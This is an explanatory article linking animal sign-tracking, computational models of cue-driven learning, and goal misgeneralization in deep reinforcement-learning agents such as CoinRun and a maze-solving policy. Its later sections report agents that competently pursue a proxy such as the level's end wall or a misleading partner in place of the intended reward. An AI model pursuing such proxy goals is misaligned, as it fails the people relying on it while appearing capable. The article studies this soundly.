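# Sign-tracking in artificial agents: when learning systems pursue the cues that predict reward

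## What is sign-tracking, and how would one recognise it in a machine?

In sign-tracking, an animal approaches and handles a cue that predicts a reward, even though the reward would come anyway. A cue here is any perceptible thing or event that predicts reward or harm, such as a light, a tone or a lever sliding out of a wall. Psychologists have studied sign-tracking mostly in pigeons and rats, partly because some animals keep doing it even when it loses them food, and partly because the rats that do it most are also more prone to seek drugs. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, shares much of its theory with the study of animal conditioning. This raises the questions of whether artificial agents also chase cues that predict reward, and what would count as evidence that they do.

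### The lever and the tray

The usual experiment today uses rats. Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses*, describe the version run by the neuroscientist Shelly Flagel and her co-workers. A lever appears for 8 seconds, and then a food pellet drops into a tray next to it, whatever the rat does. After some training, some rats, called sign-trackers, rush to the lever as soon as it appears and chew and bite it much as they would food. Others, called goal-trackers, respond to the lever by going to the tray where the food will arrive and putting their heads in. Both kinds of rat learn equally well that the lever means food. The rats' behaviour falls along a range, and Flagel's group classed the 30% that engaged the lever most as sign-trackers, the 30% that engaged it least as goal-trackers, and the rest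 as intermediate.

Sign-trackers also seem to come to value the lever itself. In a follow-up experiment, rats could poke their noses into a port to make the lever appear for 2 seconds, with no food afterwards. Both groups preferred this port to one that did nothing, but sign-trackers poked it a good deal more.

Researchers first saw the effect in pigeons while working on a practical problem. Experimenters had to train a pigeon by hand to peck a lit disc (a "key") for food, rewarding closer and closer approximations. Brown and Jenkins (1968), in *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, lit the key briefly and then gave food whatever the bird did, and the birds began to peck the key anyway. Researchers have since called this procedure autoshaping. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, report that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the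 key at some point in 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40.

There are two possible explanations for the birds' pecking. One is instrumental learning, in which an animal learns which actions to take from their consequences. A bird pecks by chance, food happens to follow, and the bird pecks again. The other is that the peck is a Pavlovian response, which has a fixed form and is triggered by a learned prediction, regardless of what the response brings about. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food, even though salivating did not bring the food. Brown and Jenkins had some evidence for the Pavlovian explanation. Food that follows a peck by chance can strengthen pecking only after the first peck, and the first peck itself depended on food following the light. Birds that got the food before the light, or light and food at unrelated times, did not reliably peck.

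### Making the peck cost food

An omission test (also called negative automaintenance) separates the two answers more strongly by making the response harmful. The cue predicts reward, but touching the cue cancels it. An animal that learns only from consequences should stop touching. Williams and Williams ran this test on pigeons soon after the autoshaping result. A key lit up for 6 seconds and then food came, but if the bird pecked the key, the light went out and no food came on that trial. Ten birds were under this rule from the start, so food had never directly followed a peck. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten began pecking and only one stopped. Birds that had first earned food by pecking slowed only slightly when the rule changed, and kept pecking through more than 1,000 trials.

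Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that only one bird collected over 90% of the food on offer, while the others lost a substantial share. They also describe a less famous part of the same work. When Williams and Williams lit a second key beside the first, which the birds could peck without losing food, the birds moved most of their pecks to it. When the experimenters secretly swapped the two keys, the birds soon switched too. The pigeons were therefore sensitive to which key went with lost food, but they could redirect their pecking to a harmless key much more easily than they could withhold it.

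*Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective* (Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen, 2006) reported nearly the opposite result. Twelve pigeons had 17 to 27 sessions of omission training, and their pecking fell to an average of 1.3 responses a minute, whether they had previously had brief autoshaping, very long autoshaping (up to 237 sessions) or a little training in pecking for food. Using a model of the decline, Sanabria and colleagues estimated that the final rate was close to the rate at which pigeons peck a key without any training. The procedures may explain the difference, since a peck switched off the light in the earlier experiment, whereas the light stayed on for a fixed time in the later one. Lesaint and colleagues suggest instead that the first set of birds happened to be mostly sign-trackers and the second mostly goal-trackers. They reproduced both results in simulation by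 changing mainly how strongly cue values influenced the choice, but they tuned the simulation by hand to fit the shape of the data, so it shows only that their explanation is possible. The safest reading is that some birds keep pecking under omission even though they lose much of their food, while others nearly stop.

A count of contacts can also miss a lot. In *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization* (2025), Townsend and Smith trained 40 rats with a lever that came out for 10 seconds before each pellet. For 20 of the rats, pressing the lever then began to cancel the pellet. The other 20 went into extinction, where the lever still appeared but food never followed. Over five sessions, recorded lever presses dropped in almost the same way in both groups, so anyone relying only on the automatic counter would have concluded that sign-tracking had faded equally.

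The video showed otherwise. A scorer who did not know which rat was in which group classed the rats' behaviour second by second, from biting and grabbing the lever down to sniffing or staring at it. In extinction the rats lost interest in the lever almost completely. Under omission most of them still directed at least 80% of their scored behaviour at it, but they had gone from biting to sniffing and light touches, which rarely produced the 25 grams of force needed to register a press. It's fair to object that sniffing the lever didn't cancel food, so these rats were no longer losing much of it. Under the omission rule they mainly kept their attraction to the lever and found a way of acting on it that lost them little food, although the presses that cancelled food never fell to zero.

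### The raccoon and the coins

Similar trouble had appeared outside the laboratory some years before autoshaping had a name. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases from the Brelands' business, which trained animals for fairs, shop displays and television commercials and had by then worked with over 6,000 animals of 38 species. One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. It managed with one coin, though it was slow to let go. With two, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them, and the rubbing got worse over time although it brought no food. Pigs that carried large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" worked briskly at first, but over weeks or months they began dropping the coins, rooting at them and tossing them in the air, and making them hungrier strengthened the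 habit. One pig eventually took about 10 minutes to move four coins some 6 feet, and did not get enough to eat in a day.

The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". In their view, the trained act drifted towards what the species naturally does to get food, as when a raccoon rubs a crayfish or a pig roots. Later writers on sign-tracking, including Townsend and Smith, count these cases as early examples of it. They fit a little loosely, because the raccoon has to handle the coin to be fed and only the extra handling is useless. In a clearer example from the same article, chickens pulled a loop to make a toy bat hit a small ball, and a good hit earned food. When the trainers removed the cage that had kept the birds off the playing field, the birds chased the ball everywhere and pecked at it, although they had never had access to it before and chasing it never brought food. All of this is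 trainers' testimony, without control groups, and the Brelands selected these cases from a larger number of failures. But the same problem recurred in one pig after another, which is hard to attribute to chance.

### Values, predictions and errors

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever learns and acts, whether a robot, a game-playing program or a simulated rat. At each step it is in a state, which is a complete description of its situation (lever out, tray empty, agent next to the tray). It takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward is a number, say 1 for a pellet and 0 for nothing. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with distant rewards usually counting for less. A state-action value is a learned value for taking a particular action in a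 particular state.

Agents commonly learn values from the reward prediction error, the gap between what the agent got and what it expected:

error = reward + γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts future rewards. After each step the agent adds a fraction of the error to the old state's value. Suppose the fraction is 0.2, the state "lever out" starts at value 0, and a pellet worth 1 always follows and ends the trial. The first pellet produces an error of 1, so the value rises to 0.2. On the next trial the error is 0.8 and the value rises to 0.36, then to 0.49, and after twenty trials it is about 0.99. By then the pellet produces almost no error, and the positive error comes earlier, when the lever appears. If the food stops, the errors turn negative and the value falls back toward 0, which is extinction.

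Brains have a similar signal. Lesaint and colleagues recount that Flagel's group measured quick bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in a part of the rat brain called the nucleus accumbens. In sign-trackers, the bursts moved from the food to the lever over training, as the error does in the example. In goal-trackers they did not, even though those rats had learned that the lever predicted food. A drug that blocks dopamine also did not stop goal-trackers from learning to go to the tray.

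An agent that works this way is model-free. It acts on stored values built up from past errors, without representing what leads to what. A model-based agent learns these relationships (pressing the lever leads to a pellet in the tray) and uses them to work out what each action would bring. If it learns that pellets are now worthless, it can recalculate at once, whereas a model-free agent keeps using its stored values until new experience lowers them.

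The distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental control is a separate one. Under instrumental control, the agent compares actions by their consequences. Under Pavlovian control, a prediction of reward triggers approach directly, without such a comparison. The omission test puts the two in conflict. Each time the bird holds back, food follows the light, which strengthens the prediction that prompts the next peck. Lesaint and colleagues warn against equating Pavlovian with model-free and instrumental with model-based, since experiments have found both kinds of learning in both kinds of conditioning.

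### Spoiling the reward

One can test whether sign-tracking depends on stored value or on a current expectation of food by giving the animal an aversion to the food. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats by presenting a lever for 8 seconds and then delivering a drop of sugar water. Later, in the home cage with no lever present, half the rats drank sugar water and immediately received an injection that made them ill. The other half got the same drink and injection a day apart, so they had no reason to connect the two. When the rats were later offered sugar water, many in the first group drank none, which showed that the procedure had worked.

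In between came the main test, in which the rats were given the lever again but no sugar water. The sugar water was withheld because a rat that tasted the spoiled drink right after the lever could learn something new about the lever. Without that taste, a rat could change its behaviour towards the lever only by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever predicts sugar water and that sugar water is now disgusting. In the devalued group, visits to the tray tended to fall, while lever presses rose. The sign-trackers carried on as before. Nearly all of the change came from goal-trackers, which visited the tray less and pressed the lever somewhat more, perhaps to fill the time.

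Two details limit what this experiment can show. First, Morrison and colleagues split the rats at the middle of the range, and hardly any were strong sign-trackers, so many of their "sign-trackers" would have counted as intermediates or goal-trackers in other studies. Second, these sign-trackers also kept visiting the tray at the usual rate after the sugar water had become repulsive. Apparently the tray had become a kind of sign for them as well, so one cannot infer the mechanism from where the animal goes.

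Studies also disagree about this result. Townsend and Smith list several earlier studies that support it, including one of Smith's own, but also four from 2018 onwards in which devaluation did reduce sign-tracking. In those four, the experimenters made the rats ill in the test chamber rather than elsewhere. Rats that fall ill at home may not fully apply what they learned there to the chamber. If so, resistance to devaluation depends partly on how the experimenter devalues the reward, and sign-tracking is more flexible than it appeared in 2015.

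### Five tests for a machine

The five tests below for sign-tracking in a machine come from this animal work. None of the studies above ran all five on the same animals, so a machine that passed them all would have met a stricter standard than any rat or pigeon in those studies.

1. The agent approaches the cue. It goes to the thing that predicts reward, or otherwise directs its actions at it. The rats that sniffed without pressing are a reason to look at the whole behaviour and not at one logged event.

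2. The approach is unnecessary for the reward. In the standard experiment the pellet comes regardless. In a machine one has to check what the training reward actually pays for, and whether the route to the goal runs through the cue anyway. If touching the object earns points, an agent that touches it is simply doing its job.

3. A learned prediction of reward drives the approach. The model here is Brown and Jenkins's comparison groups, which got lights and food but not in the right order. The equivalent is to train a second copy of the agent with the cue and the reward unrelated. If this copy goes for the cue just as much, then brightness, novelty or some built-in preference is a better explanation.

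4. The approach persists when it costs reward. This is the omission test, and it needs an agent that is still learning. A trained network with its learning switched off will repeat what it did before at any price, which is very weak evidence, whereas the pigeons had hundreds of trials in which to learn better. Persistence also comes in degrees, as the disagreement between the two pigeon studies shows.

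5. The approach persists when the reward loses its worth. The designer has to change what the reward is worth without letting the agent meet the cue and the devalued reward together. Of the five this is the least secure as a requirement, given the later rat studies. It is also easy to pass for the wrong reason, because a purely model-free agent will go on with any action it has learned, whether or not a cue attracts it.

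## Why does an agent that attaches value to features pursue the cue?

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent in the rat's place in the lever experiment should become a goal-tracker. The quickest way to eat is to be at the tray when the pellet drops, so an agent with accurate values for its actions has no reason to visit the lever first. Lesaint and colleagues built a simulated rat that visits the lever anyway. It has two learning systems, and the unusual one attaches value to objects in the scene, such as the lever, regardless of the situation and of what the agent is doing with them. They designed the agent to reproduce sign-tracking, so its sign-tracking is unsurprising, but researchers can take a simulated agent apart to find out which component is responsible, which is much harder with a rat.

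### Two learners and one choice

A simulated trial is a short chain of states and actions. When the lever appears, the agent can go to it, go to the tray or explore. If the agent goes to the lever, it handles the lever until the food arrives, then walks to the tray and eats. If it goes straight to the tray, it is already there when the food arrives. Both routes end with the agent eating, but the route through the lever takes one more step.

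One of the learning systems is a model-based planner. It works out Q(state, action), the discounted reward to expect from taking an action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. It then compares each action with the best one available:

A(state, action) = Q(state, action) − Q(state, best action)

A, called the advantage, is 0 for the best action and negative for all the others. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies its worth by 0.8. An agent that heads for the tray eats two steps later, so Q is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. An agent that heads for the lever eats three steps later, so Q is about 0.51. The advantage is therefore 0 for going to the tray and about −0.13 for going to the lever, a small penalty for the detour.

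The other system, the feature learner, is model-free and keeps a single number, V, for each feature of the scene (the lever, the tray, the food, the surroundings). The designers supply a table listing which feature each action is directed at. Going to the lever and biting the lever, for example, are both directed at the lever. After each action the feature learner makes this update:

error = reward + γ × (highest V among the features the agent could act on next) − V(feature just acted on)

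V(feature just acted on) ← V(feature just acted on) + α × error

Here γ is the discount, 0.8 in the example, and α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error added each time. The error is the usual reward prediction error, with features in place of states. An ordinary learner stores separate values for "go to the tray while the lever is out" and "go to the tray while nothing is happening", so learning about one doesn't change the other. The feature learner has only V(tray), which it uses and revises in both situations.

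The agent adds the two systems' outputs together to score each action:

score(action) = (1 − ω) × A(state, action) + ω × V(feature the action is directed at)

The Pavlovian weight ω, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much cue-driven tendencies count relative to the planner's calculation. A rule called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The agent usually picks the action with the highest score but sometimes picks another, and does so more often when the scores are close.

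Suppose the lever is worth 0.6 and the tray 0.2. With ω = 0.1, going to the lever scores about −0.06 and going to the tray 0.02, so the agent favours the tray. With ω = 0.5, the scores are about 0.24 and 0.10, so it favours the lever. The preference switches at an ω of about 0.24. Lesaint and colleagues simulated sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediate rats mainly by varying ω. They used a search algorithm to fit the other settings separately to the behaviour of each group of real rats, but the same tendencies still appeared when the simulated rats differed only in ω.

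The model attaches value to the lever itself, so the lever keeps its value in new situations. This could explain why sign-trackers worked harder than goal-trackers at a new nose port that only made the lever appear. The model can also explain why sign-trackers kept pressing after the experimenters had spoiled the sugar water elsewhere. V(lever) changes only when the agent acts on the lever, so an illness in the home cage doesn't affect it. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019) point out in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* that, in such a simple task, this resistance may not last once the agent has tasted the spoiled reward.

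### Why the lever and not the tray

Nothing described so far makes the feature learner favour cues. The tray is also a feature, and it is at least as close to the food as the lever is. If the values of the lever and the tray depended only on what happens while the lever is out, the feature learner would give the agent little reason to approach one rather than the other.

The model gets its preference for the lever from the time between trials. The lever is present only when food is on its way. The tray is there all the time, and during the wait of 30 to 150 seconds before the next trial, rats go and look into it and find nothing. The simulation doesn't act out these visits. It makes a cut in the tray's value after every trial:

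V(tray) ← (1 − u) × V(tray)

where u is larger if the agent has had more time to find the tray empty. So the feature learner ends up valuing whichever object has the better record, and in this experiment that happens to be the lever.

A shorter wait should therefore produce more goal-tracking. Cinotti and colleagues tested this by simulating agents with only one system controlling behaviour. They ran ten blocks of fifty trials, using a cut of 1% per trial to represent a short interval and 10% to represent a long one. When the feature learner alone controlled actions (ω = 1), the short interval clearly increased visits to the tray. When the planner alone controlled them (ω = 0), the interval made little or no difference. In a mixed population of 20 simulated rats, most with a high ω, lever approaches increased over training with the long interval, while tray approaches increased with the short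 one. Each simulated rat had the same ω in both conditions, so the difference was due to the interval alone.

Lee and co-workers tested the prediction on real rats in 2018, and longer intervals did increase sign-tracking. A confirmed prediction ought to be stronger evidence than a fit to known data, but Lesaint and colleagues noted when they made this one that older studies already suggested it. Cinotti and colleagues add that the result supports the feature learner but not the two-system design, since an agent without a planner would show the same effect.

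The model also got the timing of the rats' visits wrong. With short intervals, trained rats tended to go to the tray in the first 4 seconds of the lever's presentation and to the lever in the last 4. When Cinotti and colleagues gave the simulated rats a second decision within the 8 seconds, the simulated rats visited the tray more in the second half, as one would expect of an agent that plans to be there when the food drops. The suggested explanation is that real rats leave the tray to explore the lever because the lever's value is still changing and they are unsure of it. That is possible, but nobody had built it into the model beforehand.

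Two agents with identical learning rules can therefore behave quite differently because of what happens when no reward is available. An agent dominated by its feature learner may look like a goal-tracker while the intervals are short. Cinotti and colleagues call such animals "latent" sign-trackers. An agent that relies on its planner will not become a sign-tracker, however long the intervals are.

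### The omission test in numbers

In the lever experiment, a detour to the lever delays the agent by a moment at most. Under omission, the agent can lose the whole reward by making such a detour, and the planner learns this quickly. Lesaint and colleagues applied the model to pigeons under this rule, with one change described below. The full simulation has several states and eight settings, so a simplified version with invented numbers makes it easier to see why the agent keeps pecking.

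Suppose the light is on and the agent can only peck or refrain. Food is worth 1. A peck forfeits it, so the planner supplies A(peck) = −1 and A(refrain) = 0. The feature learner supplies V(light), which moves towards 1 whenever food follows the light and towards 0 whenever a peck cancels the food. The scores are:

score(peck) = (1 − ω) × (−1) + ω × V(light)

score(refrain) = 0

Let the softmax slope, which sets how sharply the choice responds to a difference in scores, be 5. The chance of a peck, p, is then:

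p = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × (ω × V(light) − (1 − ω))))

If the agent pecks on a share p of the trials, food follows the light on the remaining 1 − p, and V(light) settles around 1 − p. Substituting 1 − p for V(light) gives an equation with p on both sides, which has one solution for each ω.

With ω = 0.7, p is about 0.53, so the agent keeps losing just over half its food. With ω = 0.2, p is about 0.05. With ω = 0, when only the planner counts, p is under 0.01, and it is above zero only because softmax adds some randomness. Even with ω = 1, when the food lost by pecking doesn't affect the choice, p reaches only about 0.76, because each peck loses food and so lowers the light's learned value.

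The pecking never dies out because each trial without a peck makes a peck more likely on the next. At the resting point of the agent with ω = 0.7, the light is worth about 0.47 and the chance of a peck is 0.53. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1. If the agent doesn't peck, food arrives, the light's value rises to 0.52, and the chance of a peck on the next trial rises to 0.58. If it pecks, no food arrives, the light's value drops to 0.42, and the chance of a peck falls to 0.49. After ten trials in a row without a peck, the light would be worth about 0.81 and the chance of a peck would be 0.79.

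Lesaint and colleagues describe the same cycle in the full simulation, and it persists however long training continues. The planner already has the right answer. The feature learner is also correct in one sense, because food follows the light on about half the trials, but it has no way to record that food depends on leaving the light alone.

The only change Lesaint and colleagues made for the pigeons was to give refraining no share of the light's value. If the agent credited "refrain from pecking the light" with V(light), as it does "peck the light", the two bonuses would cancel, and the choice would depend only on the planner's −1. In the worked example with ω = 0.7, p would then be about 0.18 however valuable the light became, and the cycle would disappear. They justify the change by pointing out that people and animals in other experiments find it easier to learn to act for a reward than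 to hold still for one. That's a reasonable basis, but it makes a built-in preference for acting over not acting part of the explanation, alongside feature-level value.

### What the simulated pigeons did

Simulated pigeons with a high ω kept pecking throughout training and lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session. Those with a low ω pecked a few times at first, mostly through exploration, and then almost stopped. Lesaint and colleagues use these two kinds of bird to explain the conflict between the omission studies. They tuned the settings by hand because they lacked data precise enough to fit.

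The harmless second key is a harder test, because the model has to account for a bird that cannot stop pecking but can peck somewhere else. Lesaint and colleagues reproduced this behavior with the same settings they had used for the first experiment. The planner has no preference about which key to approach, since the agent can stand at either one and still be fed, as long as it doesn't then peck the key that cancels the food. The feature values therefore determine the choice, and they favor the harmless key because food always follows when the agent attends to it, but only sometimes when it attends to the other key.

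In the simplified example, the harmless key would be worth 1 and the key that cancels food when pecked would be worth 0.47. With ω = 0.7, the agent would approach the harmless key on about 87% of trials. On the remaining 13%, it would peck the other key about half the time, so it would lose about 7% of the food instead of 53%. The loss falls because the agent has a more valuable key to peck, not because it has become better at holding back. When the experimenters swap the keys, pecks at the formerly harmless key begin to cancel food, its value falls below the other's, and the agent switches keys, as the real birds did.

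In a further experiment, Williams and Williams added a third key that was always lit and that pigeons could also peck without losing food. The pigeons pecked it when they had no other key, but mostly abandoned it for either of the flashing keys, even the one where pecking lost them food. The model reproduces this because a light that stays on between trials loses value for the same reason as the tray. But the third key had to lose less value than the tray, since the birds pecked the key and ignored the tray, so the modellers gave it its own setting.

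Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, provide a test of the planner's influence. Their pigeons saw a red key on some trials and a white key on others. Pecking the red key cancelled the food, pecking the white key made no difference, and food came about equally often with both. The two keys should therefore have had similar feature values, so any difference in how the birds treated them would have to come from learning what a peck does. The birds were sensitive to the difference, but it did not stop them from pecking. This is roughly what an ω between 0 and 1 would produce.

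A model with this many adjustable parts can also fit too many different results. Lesaint and colleagues argue that, with the right settings, it would cover the results of two other studies. In one, guinea pigs under omission turned from the cue to the food tray. In the other, three of four squirrel monkeys did not persist in pressing the key, though the monkeys still turned towards it and sometimes approached it. Lesaint and colleagues may be right, but if the model can fit animals that persist, stop or go elsewhere, any one of these results gives it little support. A more useful suggestion is to close a door over the tray between trials. The tray would then keep its value, and pigeons under omission should peck the key less.

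### Replacing the feature learner

None of this shows that the feature learner causes the agent to go to the lever. The behavior might have another cause, such as slow learning or a conflict between any two learning systems. Lesaint and colleagues therefore built variants of the simulated rat with different components and used the search algorithm to look for settings that would make each variant behave like the real rats.

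In the decisive variant, they kept the planner but replaced the feature learner with an ordinary model-free learner that uses state-action values. They searched for settings that would produce sign-tracking and found none. With enough experience, the planner and the model-free learner arrive at the same values, so both learn to go to the tray, and combining them in any proportion gives the same policy. Changing the settings could slow the agent's learning or make it explore more, but it could not produce a lasting preference for the lever.

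The same holds in the omission example. A learner with state-action values would learn that pecking the lit key brings 0 and refraining brings 1, so it too would give pecking an advantage of −1. The score for a peck would then be (1 − ω) × (−1) + ω × (−1) = −1 for every ω, and p would stay under 0.01.

When they made the opposite change, keeping the feature learner and replacing the planner with an ordinary model-free learner, the simulated rats still divided into sign-trackers and goal-trackers, so the behaviour does not require planning. The model includes a planner because goal-trackers can learn with dopamine blocked, which should impair a system driven by prediction errors. For pigeons, Lesaint and colleagues say that an ordinary model-free learner would have worked as well as a planner.

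These comparisons show that a pair of ordinary learners is not enough, but they don't show that feature-level value is necessary. Two more variants had no feature learner. One gave a bonus for going to the lever, and the other gave separate bonuses for going to the lever and the tray. Both reproduced the basic split between kinds of rat but did worse on other findings. A fixed bonus for acting, as in an earlier model by Dayan and colleagues, also does not explain why pigeons prefer one key to another.

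Kaveri and Nakahara (2014), in *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking*, modelled the split differently. Their simulated rat divides its expectation of reward into a part attached to the cue itself and a part attached to the memory of food that the cue evokes. The first part promotes approach to the lever and the second approach to the tray. Sign-trackers learn the first part at a rate of 0.2 and the second at 0.01, and goal-trackers have these rates reversed. This reproduces the behaviour in the lever experiment, but the modellers chose in advance which object each part would lead the rat to approach. In the feature model, the agent approaches whichever object has the higher value, and that can change with the interval between trials.

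Lesaint (2014), in *Modelling animal conditioning with factored representations in dual-learning systems*, calls the result a "detrimental collaboration". Each system learns what it can, but the agent then adds together values that belong to different kinds of thing. On this account, sign-tracking comes from what the agent attaches value to, so it is not a form of slow learning and more data would not correct it.

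### Values for objects and values for actions

Most modern agents compute values from a description of the scene, using a formula whose settings they learn, usually a neural network, instead of keeping a table with one entry per state or a list with one number per object. Learning from features in this way, called function approximation, does not always make an agent chase cues. Lesaint and colleagues explain that a designer usually works with features to estimate the value of a whole situation more efficiently, hoping to get the same policy that a full table would give. In their own model, by contrast, the values of single objects compete directly to decide the next action.

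What matters is which combinations the formula can express. Take a pigeon that has to peck grain in order to eat it but must leave the light alone. The correct values are:

| | Peck | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 1 |
| Grain | 1 | 0 |

A learner with one number for the light and one for the grain cannot represent this table, because neither number depends on whether the learner pecks. If it also adds an object's value to the score of any action directed at that object, as the feature model does, every reward that follows the light makes it more likely to peck the light.

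Adding a separate value for the act of pecking does not solve the problem. Suppose the learner estimates each entry as a value for the object plus a value for the action. The top row requires pecking to be worth 1 less than refraining, and the bottom row requires it to be worth 1 more. The best compromise is to value the two actions equally, which leaves the agent undecided about whether to peck either the light or the grain. It would then peck the light half the time out of indifference rather than attraction.

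To get the table right, the learner needs a value for the combination "pecking this light", separate from its values for pecking and for the light. A table of state-action values includes one automatically. A neural network with at least one intermediate layer can learn one, because intermediate layers can respond to combinations of inputs. An agent with such a value can learn to leave the cue alone, and under omission training it should, as long as it sometimes refrains and observes the result.

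The feature learner cannot learn this no matter how long it trains, but an agent that contains one might still avoid the problem by changing ω. Lesaint and colleagues keep ω fixed for each animal but acknowledge that in reality it may vary over time. In the worked example, an agent that responded to lost food by lowering ω from 0.7 to 0.2 would cut its pecking from 53% of trials to 5%, even though the light would remain just as attractive.

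A network that can represent the right combination will not necessarily learn it, because its training errors reflect only differences that occurred in training. If food has followed the cue on every training trial, whatever the agent did with the cue, then "this object is good" and "this action on this object is good" fit the rewards equally well, and the rewards alone do not determine which one the network learns.

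## What do deep reinforcement-learning agents pursue when a cue always accompanies the reward?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments designed to show what a network does when two explanations fit its training rewards equally well but later imply different actions. The researchers trained agents on simple video games using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network with many layers turns the picture on a screen into a choice of action. In most of the games, something always accompanied the reward during training. Afterwards, they separated the two and watched where the agent went.

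### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the level. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so that end was a cue that always accompanied the reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places instead, the agent still ran and jumped competently to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin.

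The agent still picks up many coins because they often lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A simple script that cycled between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent. A success rate of nearly 60% can therefore come from an agent that isn't looking for coins.

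### Wrong goal or no goal

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent trained to maximise a reward R gets little of R in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to maximise some other reward, R′. In CoinRun, R is given for touching the coin, but the agent behaves as if the reward were for getting to the right. An agent that runs into the first enemy it meets doesn't count, because it no longer acts capably. Langosco and colleagues consider that kind of failure less dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

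Almost any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of something, so the claim that an agent "appears" to pursue a goal needs a test. Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable the agent's path is on average across agents that each seek some goal, and across "devices", fixed rules that need not aim at anything. If the path is more probable under the first, they count the agent as goal-directed. In a small grid, where they could calculate both averages, they put the probability of being goal-directed at 99.99% for an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position, and at about 7% for one that had memorised a route and then got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so judging the video-game agents depends on watching them and running further tests. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also requires the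 reward to be low but doesn't specify how low.

This kind of failure requires two conditions. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new levels, and there must be a proxy, something that accompanies the intended reward during training but may not accompany it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but the agent may still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the proxy instead when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it provides more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

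In reward misspecification, by contrast, the training reward is given for something other than what the designer wanted. An agent can then score highly on that reward without doing what the designer wanted, whereas the CoinRun agent scores poorly on the reward that trained it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a definition that is stricter in one respect. They require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which provisionally means that a little extra training or prompting would make it do so. In one of their examples, the cue is a partner. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and in training a partner that knew the order sometimes went with it. The agent learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although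 its input included the points it had just received. It lost points repeatedly and scored worse than if it had done nothing.

These tests all used trained networks that had stopped learning, so none is an omission test. Shah and colleagues describe one agent that kept learning. It earned points by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time, but it eventually learned to leave enough standing. The game has no separate cue, so this is only indirect evidence that a deep agent would give up a proxy that kept reducing its reward.

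### The actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method in which the network learns two outputs at once. The critic estimates the value of the current state, and the actor gives the probability of each action. During training, the actor shifts towards actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. After training, the actor alone determines what the agent does.

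Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned in CoinRun by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate typically peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, whereas an actor that sought out the states its critic rated highest would have stopped at the peak or come back to it.

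The critic had learned to assign high value to the place by the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. They plausibly differed because they were trained for different tasks. The critic had to estimate how soon the reward would come, which the end wall predicts well. The actor only had to choose the next move, and moving right was nearly always a good choice.

This complicates any explanation based on feature-level value. In the simulated rat, a high value for the lever directly draws the agent towards it. The CoinRun critic also assigned value to the wall, which merely accompanied the reward, but this value did not draw the agent to the wall after training. Someone who had inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would run to the wall and stay there. A high learned value for a cue is therefore poor evidence that an agent of this type will approach it.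 An agent that chooses actions directly from state-action values has no separate actor and might behave differently, but Langosco and colleagues did not test one.

### The cheese and the corner

In another game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner. They report that when they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

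Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network from the same experiments. During its training, the cheese had always been within a block of 5 × 5 squares in the top right corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent came to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. They could predict which way it would go in 82% of the mazes from just three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line.

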